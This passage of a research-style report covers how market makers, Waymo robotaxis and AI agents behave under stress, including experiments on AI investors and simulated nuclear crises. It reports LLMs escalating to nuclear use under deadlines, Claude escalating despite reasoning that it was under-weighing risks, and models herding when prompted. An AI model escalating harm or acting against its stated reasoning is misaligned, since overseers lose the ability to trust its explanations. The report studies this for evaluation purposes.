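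An evaluator could therefore have seen before 6 May, from the high-frequency traders' trades on calm days, how little they were willing to hold and that they sold into falling prices. The evaluator could have identified the danger by comparing the traders' usual limit with the size of a large institution's sell order, but could not have predicted when such an order would arrive.

### When many stocks move at once

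The Flash Crash is one event, so it cannot show what usually happens. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) studied tens of thousands of smaller shocks in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*. The details below come from the accepted text, which is also a chapter of Sokolov (2017), *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets*. The data cover trades by 26 high-frequency firms in 40 large stocks on Nasdaq in 2008 and 2009. The researchers divided trading into ten-second intervals, removed the part of each stock's return that the overall market explained, and kept the most extreme 0.1%. This left 45,200 price moves, averaging about half a percent.

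For each price move, the researchers counted the shares that high-frequency traders bought or sold in the direction of the move by trading against other traders' standing orders. They then subtracted the shares that high-frequency traders supplied against the move through their own standing orders. A positive result means the group added to the move, and a negative result means it absorbed some of the pressure.

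| Stocks with an extreme move in the same ten seconds | Observations | Net shares traded with the move, per stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,402 | −1,295 |
| 2 | 7,326 | −55 (not significantly different from zero) |
| 3 | 4,353 | +389 |
| 5 | 2,210 | +288 |
| 10 | 690 | +796 |
| 11 or more | 3,584 | +1,684 |

High-frequency traders steadied a stock when it moved alone but added to the pressure when several moved together. Across all 45,200 moves, they supplied an average of 243 net shares per move, which supports the claim that they provide liquidity in extreme conditions on average. But 57% of the observations come from moves in two or more stocks at once, where they took an average of 549 shares.

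Larger moves did not cause the switch. The traders supplied a net 116 shares in the smallest quarter of the extreme moves and 546 in the largest. A test that applied bigger and bigger shocks to a single stock would therefore have suggested that these firms became more helpful as conditions worsened. But when a stock had several extreme moves in the same direction on one day, the net supply fell from 717 shares at the first to 315 at the fourth, and it was no longer statistically significant at the fifth.

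Sokolov attributes the change to limits on the risk a firm can take across its whole portfolio. The chapter roughly measures this risk by estimating how much high-frequency traders as a group could lose in the next ten seconds if prices moved sharply against them. The figure was $287 in ordinary intervals, $936 when one stock had an extreme move and over $5,000 when more than ten did. A firm that can absorb selling in one stock may have to cut its risk when many stocks are being sold. The data combine all 26 firms, so they cannot show which ones reached a limit.

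High-frequency traders normally trade in the direction of a price move, even on quiet days. In moves involving several stocks, they did so less than their usual behavior would predict for moves of that size. So when they switch from steadying prices in one-stock moves to pushing them further in moves involving several, they are partly returning to their normal behavior. The data also cover only Nasdaq, which had 30–40% of the trading in these stocks, so the firms could have been taking liquidity elsewhere while supplying it there.

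The length of the interval also matters. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) examined 74 Nasdaq stocks between 2008 and 2010 and found that high-frequency traders significantly worsened extreme moves lasting 1.5 seconds, contrary to the result of Brogaard and colleagues. Both findings could be correct, because a firm that sells in the first second of a fall and buys more than it sold over the next nine counts as a buyer in a ten-second total. Sokolov's second-by-second chart shows no such pattern on average, though one lasting a few thousandths of a second is possible, according to the chapter. The samples also differ, since Desagre and colleagues included medium and small stocks.

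### Market makers that stay away

Voluntary market makers trade alongside designated ones on the Toronto Stock Exchange, which allows a direct comparison. Anand and Venkataraman studied 1,286 stocks there over 245 days in 2006. The exchange's records identified only the designated market makers, so the researchers built a statistical profile of that group from features such as how often an account supplied standing orders and how little it held overnight. They treated other accounts that fitted the profile as voluntary market makers.

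The researchers counted a market maker as participating in a stock if it traded there that day. Voluntary market makers participated on 31% of days when a stock's volatility was low and on 42% when it was high. Their own trading might have caused the high volatility, so the researchers also looked at the day before companies announced their earnings, when the risk came from outside the market. Participation rose then too, from 48.7% to 51%.

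Higher trading volume had the opposite effect and raised participation by voluntary market makers, which was 44% on high-volume days and 28% on low-volume days. In small companies' stocks, it fell from 22% on high-volume days to 4% on low-volume days, but it changed little in large stocks. Market makers take longer to resell what they buy when volume is low, which raises their inventory risk. When the voluntary market makers were absent, the designated ones built up positions five to ten times as large during the day. Customers still wanted to trade, so a lack of demand does not fully explain the low participation.

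These results do not show that voluntary market makers would stay through a crash. A firm that trades at 10 a.m. and leaves at noon counts as present for the day, and by that measure nearly every intermediary was present on 6 May 2010, the day of the Flash Crash. Anand and Venkataraman also excluded days when a stock moved by 12% or more, about 1% of the sample, and they note that 2006 had no event like the Flash Crash. Low volume does not describe a crash either, since E-mini volume more than doubled on the day of the Flash Crash.

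*Market Conditions, Fragility and the Economics of Market Making*, the later version of the study, found that market makers scaled back together both within a stock and across stocks, and that the problem extended to larger stocks and to active firms. Joint withdrawal matters more than the average level of participation. In a hypothetical market, ten market makers are each present in 90% of stressed minutes. A seller would find none of them in one minute out of ten if they left together, compared with one minute out of ten billion if they left independently.

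### Whether selling or withdrawal causes the crash

A market maker that stops buying when it holds as much as it can afford is managing its risk sensibly. Anand and Venkataraman accept that withdrawal need not indicate a market failure. On this view, the selling that comes first causes the crash, and it is unreasonable to blame the firms that decline to absorb it. The Brady report, the official US inquiry into the crash of October 1987, likewise emphasized mechanical selling by portfolio insurers.

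The evidence from 2010 partly supports this. The sell order was more than twelve times the largest combined position the intermediaries took on. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a model in which market makers find it costly to be present all the time, so they keep too little capacity to absorb a sudden wave of selling, and prices can crash without bad news. Brogaard and colleagues found little evidence that high-frequency traders start extreme price moves.

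But the selling alone does not explain how far prices fell. When the exchange paused trading, the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell. FOW reports that it kept selling until 2:51, while the price was rising. The main change at 2:45 was that buyers returned. Heavy selling probably started the crash, and the shortage of buyers determined how deep it went. High-frequency traders made that shortage worse by selling too.

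A technical fault at the Euronext exchange shows what happens when liquidity providers disappear without a wave of selling. On 3 May 2023, the fault prevented the exchange's registered liquidity providers from sending orders for just over three hours. Pugh's *Markets without makers* reports measurements by a trade association of such firms. The gap between the best buying and selling prices was almost 14% wider than its average over the previous 30 days, and the quantity available at those prices fell to less than two-thirds of normal. The gap widened more for larger orders, by 20% for a €5,000 trade and 35% for a €10,000 trade.

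The association has an interest in showing that its members are valuable, but even its figures point to higher trading costs rather than a crash. Investors could also trade on other exchanges where the firms were still active. Trading would have been harder if the firms had withdrawn everywhere. The accident therefore shows how much their absence raises trading costs on an ordinary morning, but the increase may not be the same in a panic.

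Rain provided another natural experiment, because it disrupts the microwave links that the fastest trading firms use to send prices between Chicago and New York. In another chapter of the thesis, Sokolov finds that trading became cheaper and volatility fell during these disruptions, because the fastest firms could no longer exploit slower traders' outdated prices. An evaluator who treats "high-frequency trading" as a single service would therefore confuse the effect of removing a firm's speed advantage with the effect of removing its orders.

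### How to measure behavior by regime

An evaluator can reuse methods from these studies. The list of firms should come from calm days and stay fixed, so that firms that fail remain in the sample. The evaluator should then divide the record into calm and stressed periods using more than one definition of stress, because the results above differ depending on whether stress means high volatility, low volume, a large move in one stock or simultaneous moves in many.

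Within each regime, the evaluator needs three separate measures. Participation shows which firms are still trading, and the evaluator should measure it over minutes or seconds, because daily figures hide short absences. Quoted depth is the quantity that firms offer to buy or sell at or near the current price. Net position shows how much a firm has absorbed and how close it is to its limit.

These measures can conflict. Before the pause on 6 May, participation was high and positions were within their normal range, but buy-side depth had fallen by more than 99%. Participation and positions can be calculated from completed trades, while measuring depth requires a record of orders, including cancelled ones. Kirilenko and colleagues had only completed trades, so they could not see which firms had removed their buy orders.

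The evaluator should also calculate each measure for all firms together, because the average firm's record does not show whether firms leave at the same moment. For an AI service, the evaluator might measure participation as the share of requests each provider accepts, depth as the spare capacity it offers, and net position as its backlog of unfinished work. A provider that accepts every request on calm days but has almost no spare capacity would resemble the E-mini's intermediaries before the crash.

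### How far the records reach

Even large samples contain few independent crises. Brogaard and colleagues studied 25,798 observations of extreme moves that hit several stocks at once, but a shock that hits ten stocks counts as ten observations. Shocks hit 3.5 stocks on average, so there were only about 7,400 separate shocks. The 3,584 observations in the most widespread group come from at most 325 shocks. Two-thirds of all the extreme moves occurred in September, October and November 2008, so the results largely describe how these firms behaved in a single financial crisis.

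The records of other crises are harder to use. During the crash of October 1987, many dealers did not answer their telephones, and trading records do not include unanswered calls. In March 2020, dealers offered to trade much smaller quantities of US government bonds while investors rushed to sell. The Federal Reserve made large purchases while the market was still in trouble, so nobody can observe how long the dealers would have kept their offers small without them. The hourly prices that Aldridge and colleagues used for the cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025 show how far the coins fell, but not which market makers had withdrawn.

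No crisis has a true control group, since researchers cannot rerun 6 May 2010 with market makers obliged to stay. The closest substitute in these studies is Anand and Venkataraman's comparison of the same traders in stocks where they had such an obligation and stocks where they did not. It led to similar conclusions about when voluntary market makers withdraw, but only for the conditions of 2006.

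Brogaard and colleagues used data from 2008 and 2009, and their accepted text notes that high-frequency firms may have changed how they trade since then. But some market makers withdrew under stress long before trading programs existed. *Minimum obligations of market makers* traces London's market makers back to the late 1700s and describes how early market makers, before exchanges gave them duties, stopped trading when prices became too volatile and waited for conditions to return to normal. An evaluator can therefore expect a new provider without obligations to withdraw at some level of stress, but needs data on that provider to find that level.

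## Deployed AI systems that failed or were withdrawn under stress

Waymo's driverless taxis have since shown the same pattern as those trading records, working well on ordinary days but causing trouble under stress. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes, where some blocked buses, fire crews and an ambulance.

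### The blackout of 20 December 2025

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A car that could not determine whether it was safe to go could request confirmation from a remote worker, and then waited in place for an answer. On ordinary days the answer usually came promptly.

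The times below come from Waymo's filing to the state regulator (2026), the news site Smart Cities Dive (2025), and *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the city's emergency services.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark |
| 1:09 | The power company begins to see a significant outage, which peaks about two hours later |
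| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | Reports of stopped cars reach their peak |

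Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

### How the requests became a queue

Waymo has not disclosed how many requests it received, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose remote staff can clear 80 requests a minute. On a calm day, 20 arrive each minute, and every car gets an answer almost at once. In the blackout, 120 arrive each minute, so the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After 30 minutes, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new request will wait 15 minutes while staff clear those ahead of it. After an hour, the wait is 30 minutes.

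Response times on calm days do not predict this. The staff in the example would still keep up if requests tripled to 60 a minute, so a test at three times the normal load would suggest that they had plenty of spare capacity. The backlog grows only when requests exceed 80 a minute, but it remains after the surge ends. If requests fell back to 20 a minute after half an hour, staff would need another 20 minutes to clear the 1,200 still waiting.

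If cars send no further requests while they wait, the backlog can never exceed the number of cars, which was 829 in San Francisco. The example leaves out this limit, but a fleet reaches it only when every car is standing still.

A small staff can normally serve a large fleet because cars need help at different times and for different reasons. In March 2026 Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The blackout made cars across the city request help at the same time and for the same reason. This herding came from the cars' shared design and did not require them to copy one another.

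Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it first deployed the cars, and that they worked well in smaller power outages. A larger fleet in a larger outage produced far more requests at once, a load that the smaller outages could not have tested.

The jam may also have made itself worse. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stopped cars were blocking other Waymo cars. Answering the second car in a line achieves nothing until the first one moves, so the order of the answers matters as well as their speed. Before Waymo had explained the backlog, Smith speculated that the company ranked requests poorly and treated each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system. Waymo later told a city hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems, according to SFCTA, the county transportation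 authority. That is consistent with Smith's speculation but does not confirm it.

### Fallbacks that failed with the cars

Riders lost the service while the blackout also disrupted subway stations and, for a time, trains under the bay. Waymo said most trips in progress finished before service stopped. People who had never ordered a Waymo may have been harmed more. Besides the ambulance, stopped cars held up seven city transit vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes.

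Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's 911 dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The calls took up dispatchers' time while they were handling about 43% more emergency calls than on an average day. Six months earlier, during an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had called the line five times without an effective response, and SFMTA reports that Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

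The city could also send messages asking companies to keep their cars away from an emergency. It sent two about a fire near Grant Avenue, at 5:32 and 5:37, but a Waymo car still blocked one of the fire crews. At 5:53 a dispatcher was on hold with Waymo, waiting to ask it to move the car.

Suspending the service, the last resort, stopped new rides but did not clear the cars already stuck, and the city received more reports in the two hours after the suspension than at any other time. A stopped car still blocks a lane, unlike a trading program, which stops adding to the selling once someone switches it off. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the safe state an automated car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard, because a car that pauses in moving traffic where a human driver would keep going has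 arguably not reached a safe state.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, said the blackout did not affect the company's cars in San Francisco, which had human drivers on board. He was promoting a competitor to Waymo, but the comparison is still useful because a driver in every car provides a fallback that grows with the fleet, unlike a fixed pool of remote staff.

### Waymo's changes and the regulators' response

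Waymo has since added an alert that warns its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that they can respond sooner. The company can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more information and reduces the number of requests. In the invented example, cutting requests from 120 a minute to 80 would prevent a backlog. Waymo also told the city hearing that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but it gave no numbers.

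A car that requests help less often makes more decisions without it, and a mistake could then cause a collision instead of a delay. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* describes the company's choice between being cautious, which can obstruct traffic, and driving through a dark signal so that other cars can move. The change to reduce requests also applies only to power cuts. After an earthquake, cars might request help because of debris or damaged roads, and marking a blackout would not reduce those requests.

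Experts differed on what went wrong. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Smith's criticism also covers the cars' design, including where they wait for help. An engineer could check where a car waits by sending a single car to a dark intersection, but finding the operational failure would require hundreds of cars requesting help at once, along with the people who respond to them.

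No regulator appears to have published a finding on what caused the jam, but new state rules address some of its consequences. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces that companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and that local emergency officials can issue electronic orders to keep cars out of an area. The department adopted the rules on 28 April 2026, and Digital Policy Alert gives 1 July as the effective date of the emergency provisions. A 2024 state law had already set the 30-second requirement before the blackout.

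In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion into more of the state. The Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff first asked the company how it protects riders during operational disruptions. San Diego's transit agency objected to the expansion, citing the blackout. Staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review because the motor vehicle department oversees road safety and the Commission handles wider policy in a separate proceeding. A proposed decision in that proceeding, the Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covers matters such as exemptions, permits and airports, and its table of contents has no heading for blackouts or emergency planning.

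### Gaps in the incident reports

The explanation of the jam as a queue therefore rests mainly on Waymo's own account, which differs from the city's in places. Waymo told the regulator that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. City records show that one of its cars blocked firefighters at 2:20, but not why it had stopped. They also show dispatchers calling the company from about 3:00. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had to move a car, while the city documented at least four. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in early January the company spoke of a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed emergency vehicles. Waymo released its count of stops three weeks later.

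Even with that count, nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, listed the missing data, including the number of requests, the response times and the number of cars stuck at dark intersections. Dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, because some stops had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic. The filing also gives no figure for a normal Saturday, so the increase due to the blackout is unknown. The count excludes stops shorter than two minutes, which the Alliance points out can also cause long backups.

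KQED and SFCTA also misstated the figures when repeating them. Both described more than 1,500 stalled cars, but only 829 were in the area. They had apparently counted each stop as a separate car.

The city's count has a baseline but depends on what people noticed and reported. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Staff were too busy to record everything, so the true number was probably higher. Residents may also have been quicker to report a stopped car in a blackout than on a normal evening. Online videos are even more selective. Mission Local (2025) described groups of up to five stalled Waymos at street corners, but people have little reason to film a car that crosses a dark intersection safely.

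Crash rates, the usual measure of a driverless car's safety, would have missed the problem of cars waiting at dark traffic signals. Waymo says its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers in San Francisco, but that comparison doesn't count the delay when a car waits at a dark signal with an ambulance behind it.

### When a government order removes the model

An AI service can also become unavailable while its model is working normally. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced Claude models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the episode as part of a de facto licensing system, although the government's official framework for testing models is voluntary.

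Customers lost access to those two models for 19 days. Nobody could have predicted this by testing the models under stress, because a government decision caused it. Customers could prepare only by having a substitute ready. An older model might be enough for routine work, but not for tasks that needed the newer model's abilities. A rival company's model is a safer substitute only if the same government is unlikely to restrict both. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, so customers who used two American providers were less protected than they might have thought.

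### How far AI agents already trade

In finance, AI agents mostly advise people and seldom trade. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, published a survey of British firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the results from the 105 firms that answered the survey's detailed questions about agents.

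| What firms use AI agents for | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Supporting human decisions | 80% |
| Acting within predefined rules | 46% |
| Acting with human approval for certain steps | 22% |
| Acting with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Sensitive tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments, including plans for the next year | 9% at most |

In this sample, 2% is about two firms. The regulators present the results as describing the firms that took part, so the shares may differ across the whole industry. Large trading firms elsewhere are also cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

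No market crisis appears to have been traced to LLM agents so far, but this is weak evidence that they are safe, because so few have been in a position to cause one. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee expects the risk to grow as agents are used more. The committee warned in November 2026 that agents at different institutions could amplify volatility and pressure on liquidity if they respond to similar information.

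Firms depend on shared suppliers. Outside vendors provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider highly important, up from 35% two years earlier. The three largest providers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Only 24% of firms said they understood their vendors' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the vendors' own assurances, according to 凤凰网. If a vendor's system fails, several banks could lose the analysis their traders use at the same time, even if those traders make every decision themselves.

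The firms that require human approval for certain steps have an arrangement much like Waymo's. A few people can approve every request promptly on a calm day, but in a panic many agents would probably send requests at once, and prices could move a long way before staff responded. Withholding approval is the cautious choice for any single trade, but if an agent is supposed to keep offering prices, a long wait for approval has the same effect as withdrawing from the market. Before a crisis, a firm can measure how many requests its staff can approve in a minute and compare that with the number it would receive if all its agents sent requests at once.

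## Experiments on how AI agents decide under pressure

Few AI agents have traded through a real crisis, so researchers have simulated crises to test them. An experiment can give the same agent the same task with and without a source of pressure, a comparison that trading records never allow. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on two kinds of AI investor and found a different weakness in each.

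### The fund-redemption game

Fifty investors each own one share in a fund. Thirty of them must decide at the same time whether to redeem their share for $1 now or stay until the fund's investments mature. The other 20 always stay. If nobody redeems, each share pays V dollars at maturity.

To raise $1 for an investor who leaves, the fund must sell $1.25 of assets, because it cannot sell them quickly at full price. The investors who stay bear that cost. If W investors redeem, staying pays

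V × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

When V is $1.20, an investor who stays gets $1.20 if nobody else leaves, $1.00 if 20 others leave and $0.79 if all 29 others leave. An investor who expects most of the others to leave should therefore leave too, even though everyone would do better if they all stayed.

If V is below $1.00, redeeming is best whatever the others do. If V is above $1.53, staying is best even if everyone else redeems. Between those values, it is stable for everyone to stay or for everyone to redeem, because an investor who switched alone would do worse.

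The first kind of AI investor uses Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each agent keeps one score for redeeming and one for staying at each level of V. After every round, it replaces the score of the action it took with 0.9 times the old score plus 0.1 times the payoff. In each round, it either explores by picking an action at random or takes the action with the higher score. The chance of exploring falls from 100% to below 1% by the end of 500,000 rounds. The researchers repeated this training 25 times.

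All 30 Q-learning agents redeemed when V was below about $1.12 and stayed when it was higher, as investors would if they expected each of the others to decide by tossing a coin.

### The hot stove effect

The researchers then added default risk. In this version the fund pays either $2 a share or nothing, with probabilities that keep the average payout at V. When V is $1.60, for example, the fund has an 80% chance of paying $2 and a 20% chance of defaulting. An investor who cares only about the average return should behave as before.

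The Q-learning agents kept redeeming until V reached about $1.70. When V was $1.60, they took a guaranteed $1 even though staying would have earned more on average, whatever the others did.

Anand and colleagues attribute the bias to the hot stove effect, a term that Denrell and March coined in 2001 for overreaction to bad experiences. A cat that has sat on a hot stove will avoid cold stoves as well, so it never learns that they are safe. In the game, each default multiplies the score for staying by 0.9. Starting from 1.60, five defaults in a row lower the score to 0.94, below the score of 1 for redeeming. The chance of five in a row is only 1 in 3,125, but over tens of thousands of rounds it is almost certain. The agent then redeems, and because it explores less and less, it becomes less likely to see the payoffs that would correct its mistake.

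The bias took time to develop. At a V of $1.60, the agents first learned to stay, then drifted toward redeeming as defaults accumulated. The agents that gave the least weight to new payoffs were still staying when the simulation ended. Agents that later emptied the fund would therefore have passed a shorter test.

To confirm that the size of the rare loss had driven the agents' behavior, the researchers made defaults less severe without changing the average return. When investors recovered $0.75 in a default instead of nothing, the V at which the agents began staying fell by about $0.40, and they no longer redeemed where staying was always best. In another variation, all 50 investors could redeem and the fund could run out of cash, so even those who redeemed might get nothing. This worsened the bias, and the agents redeemed until V reached about $1.90.

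### Language models that disagree

The second kind of investor was an LLM agent running DeepSeek's R1-0528 model. The researchers sent 30 separate requests with the same prompt, which set out the payoffs in full. They kept randomness to a minimum and ran the experiment three times. Default risk made almost no difference to these agents. The agents calculated the average return and compared it with $1, which was correct because the prompt told them to maximize their return.

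The agents' weakness appeared in the middle range, where everyone staying and everyone redeeming are both stable outcomes. Some agents stayed and others redeemed, although all were copies of one model with identical instructions. Tiny numerical differences between requests were enough to make their reasoning diverge. Some agents expected the rest to choose the outcome that was best for everyone, some treated staying and redeeming as equally likely, and some protected themselves against the worst case. Such a group is less likely to empty the fund all at once, but its behavior is harder to predict.

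The LLM agents agreed again when their information was less precise. In a further version, each agent saw only a private estimate of the fund's strength, equivalent to an error of up to $0.10 in V. The LLM agents now all reasoned that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below some cutoff. Across the range of V, the share that redeemed was close to the theoretical prediction. The match was looser in the one run the paper describes in detail, where V was $1.10 and 16 of the 30 agents redeemed. The paper's formula gives an average of about 22. Imprecise estimates had the opposite effect on the Q-learning agents, which redeemed more than the theory predicts.

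Tests of single agents would not have revealed the disagreement. When the researchers had one agent of each kind play as the only active investor, both switched from redeeming to staying at about $1.00, as they should.

The comparison between the two kinds of agent is flawed because the LLM agents read the probability of default in their prompt, while the Q-learning agents had to learn it from their losses. An LLM agent that remembered its own past losses might also become too cautious. Anand and colleagues suggest combining reasoning and learning in one agent as a next step.

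### Herding in language models and people

The Q-learning agents ran because they had overestimated the danger. Investors may also run because they see others running, and Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested whether LLMs do this more than people. The two Federal Reserve economists repeated an earlier experiment, replacing its 32 financial professionals from London with four LLMs. Each model played four sessions of eight traders.

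The traders buy and sell an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time and can see the earlier trades. A formula adjusts the price after every trade. In the first version of the game, the price fully reflects past trades, so following the crowd is never profitable. In the second, the price adjusts too slowly, so following the crowd is sometimes profitable.

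| Share of decisions | Professionals | Average of four LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the private signal, first version | 45.7% | 61.0% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal, first version | 19.0% | 9.4% |
| Followed the private signal, second version | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal, second version | 12.0% | 0% |

The LLMs never herded in either version. When they ignored their signals, they traded against the crowd. But this came partly from a mistake, because they mostly left the earlier trades out of their calculations. In the second version, following the crowd would have been more profitable in 37% of their decisions.

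The restraint was also easy to remove. When the prompt included guidance on when herding would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the second version, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the experiment's currency. A trading firm could have the same effect by tuning its agents for profit. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* adds that herding raises the risk of extreme losses whether or not it is profitable.

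Hansen and Lee also changed the colors of the signals. With green for good news and red for bad, the models followed their signals in 98.5% of decisions in the second version. When the instructions reversed the two colors, that share fell to 50.8%, and 25% of decisions were exactly backward. All the backward decisions came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got every decision wrong. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, performed about as well as before. A reader who saw only the average over the four models might infer a moderate weakness in all of them.

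### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

Time pressure is a more familiar form of stress. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions, which Payne scored on a scale that ran up to 1,000. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

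| | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Times GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear weapons use | 1 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2's median peak of escalation | 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) | 900 (between a strategic nuclear threat and a final warning) |
| Claude Sonnet 4's median peak of escalation | about 850 (a strategic nuclear threat) | about 850 |

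GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games and aggressive in the games with deadlines. If the results were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as 1 in 6 versus 8 in 8 about three times in 1,000. The cause is harder to identify, because the games with deadlines also had different stories.

The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power between states. In one deadline scenario, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". Another described defeat as the end of the nation's independence and included the words "all options must be considered". In the deadline games, the side holding more territory when time ran out also won. The higher stakes, the scoring rule or the explicit encouragement to consider all options could have caused some or all of the escalation. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that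 of the scenario, but argues that the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadline was the cause.

The simulation included random accidents that could replace a chosen action with a more severe one. These accidents twice turned lesser actions chosen by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war.

The experiment shows that GPT-5.2's restraint depended on the situation, but not that a deadline alone removed it. Payne could test the deadline's effect directly by running all seven scenarios with and without a time limit, keeping the text and opponents the same.

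### Paired calm and stressed tests

The same design works for any AI agent. An evaluator writes calm and stressed versions of a task that differ in one respect, runs the agent on both many times, and reports the difference in results. An average over both versions can hide this difference. Across all of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear weapons use least often, 64% of the time compared with 79% for Gemini and 86% for Claude, but it reached that level in every game with a deadline.

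Pairing also makes a change easier to detect. In an invented example, an agent attempts 100 tasks, each in a calm and a stressed version. It fails both versions of one task, only the calm version of another, and only the stressed version of 11 more. It therefore fails 2% of the calm versions and 12% of the stressed ones, an average of 7%. Of the 12 tasks where the result changed, 11 changed for the worse. If stress had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time.

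The experiments above come close to this standard to different degrees.

| Agent | What changed | Calm result | Stressed result | Clean pair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning investors | Default risk, with the same average return | All stay once V exceeds about $1.12 | All stay only once V exceeds about $1.70 | Yes |
| DeepSeek investors | Default risk, with the same average return | Disagreement in the middle range | Almost unchanged | Yes |
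| Four LLM traders | Meaning of the signal colors | 98.5% followed their signals | 50.8% followed their signals | Nearly |
| GPT-5.2 as a national leader | Deadline, scenario and scoring | Reached nuclear use in 1 of 6 | Reached nuclear use in 8 of 8 | No |

Evaluations that report the difference between an AI agent's behavior in calm conditions and under pressure should also report the calm result. Claude's median escalation did not change with a deadline, but only because it was already making strategic nuclear threats without one. An evaluator who looked only at the difference would have rated it as steady.

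When agents act as a group, the evaluator should run the whole group repeatedly and record how many leave in each run. As with the market makers, an average redemption rate of 50% could mean either that half the investors leave in every run or that all of them leave in half the runs.

### Whether stated reasoning explains the choice

Reading an LLM agent's explanation of why it stayed calm may not let an evaluator predict when it will stop being calm. When the second version of Hansen and Lee's experiment used neutral colors, the two Claude models followed their signals every time, and both calculated the asset's value from the signal alone in about 99% of their explanations. Despite this similarity, reversing red and green made one model fail completely and left the other nearly unaffected.

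Anand and colleagues used another LLM to extract each DeepSeek agent's beliefs from its reasoning. Agents that expected others to stay also stayed, and those that expected others to leave redeemed. The extraction method partly produces this link, because the prompt gave the second model the agent's decision and asked it to find the belief behind it. The agents' arithmetic is better evidence. When V was $1.20, they correctly calculated that staying and redeeming would pay the same if 20 others left. This shows that they understood the game, but not that the calculation determined their choice.

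On one turn in Payne's games, Claude reasoned that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", but still escalated sharply on that turn.

A paired test could directly check an agent's explanation for redeeming. If the agent's reasoning says it is redeeming because it expects others to redeem, the evaluator can rerun the task with a prompt stating that the others will stay. If the agent still redeems when staying would pay more, the stated belief was probably not the reason.

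### Prompts, older models and described crises

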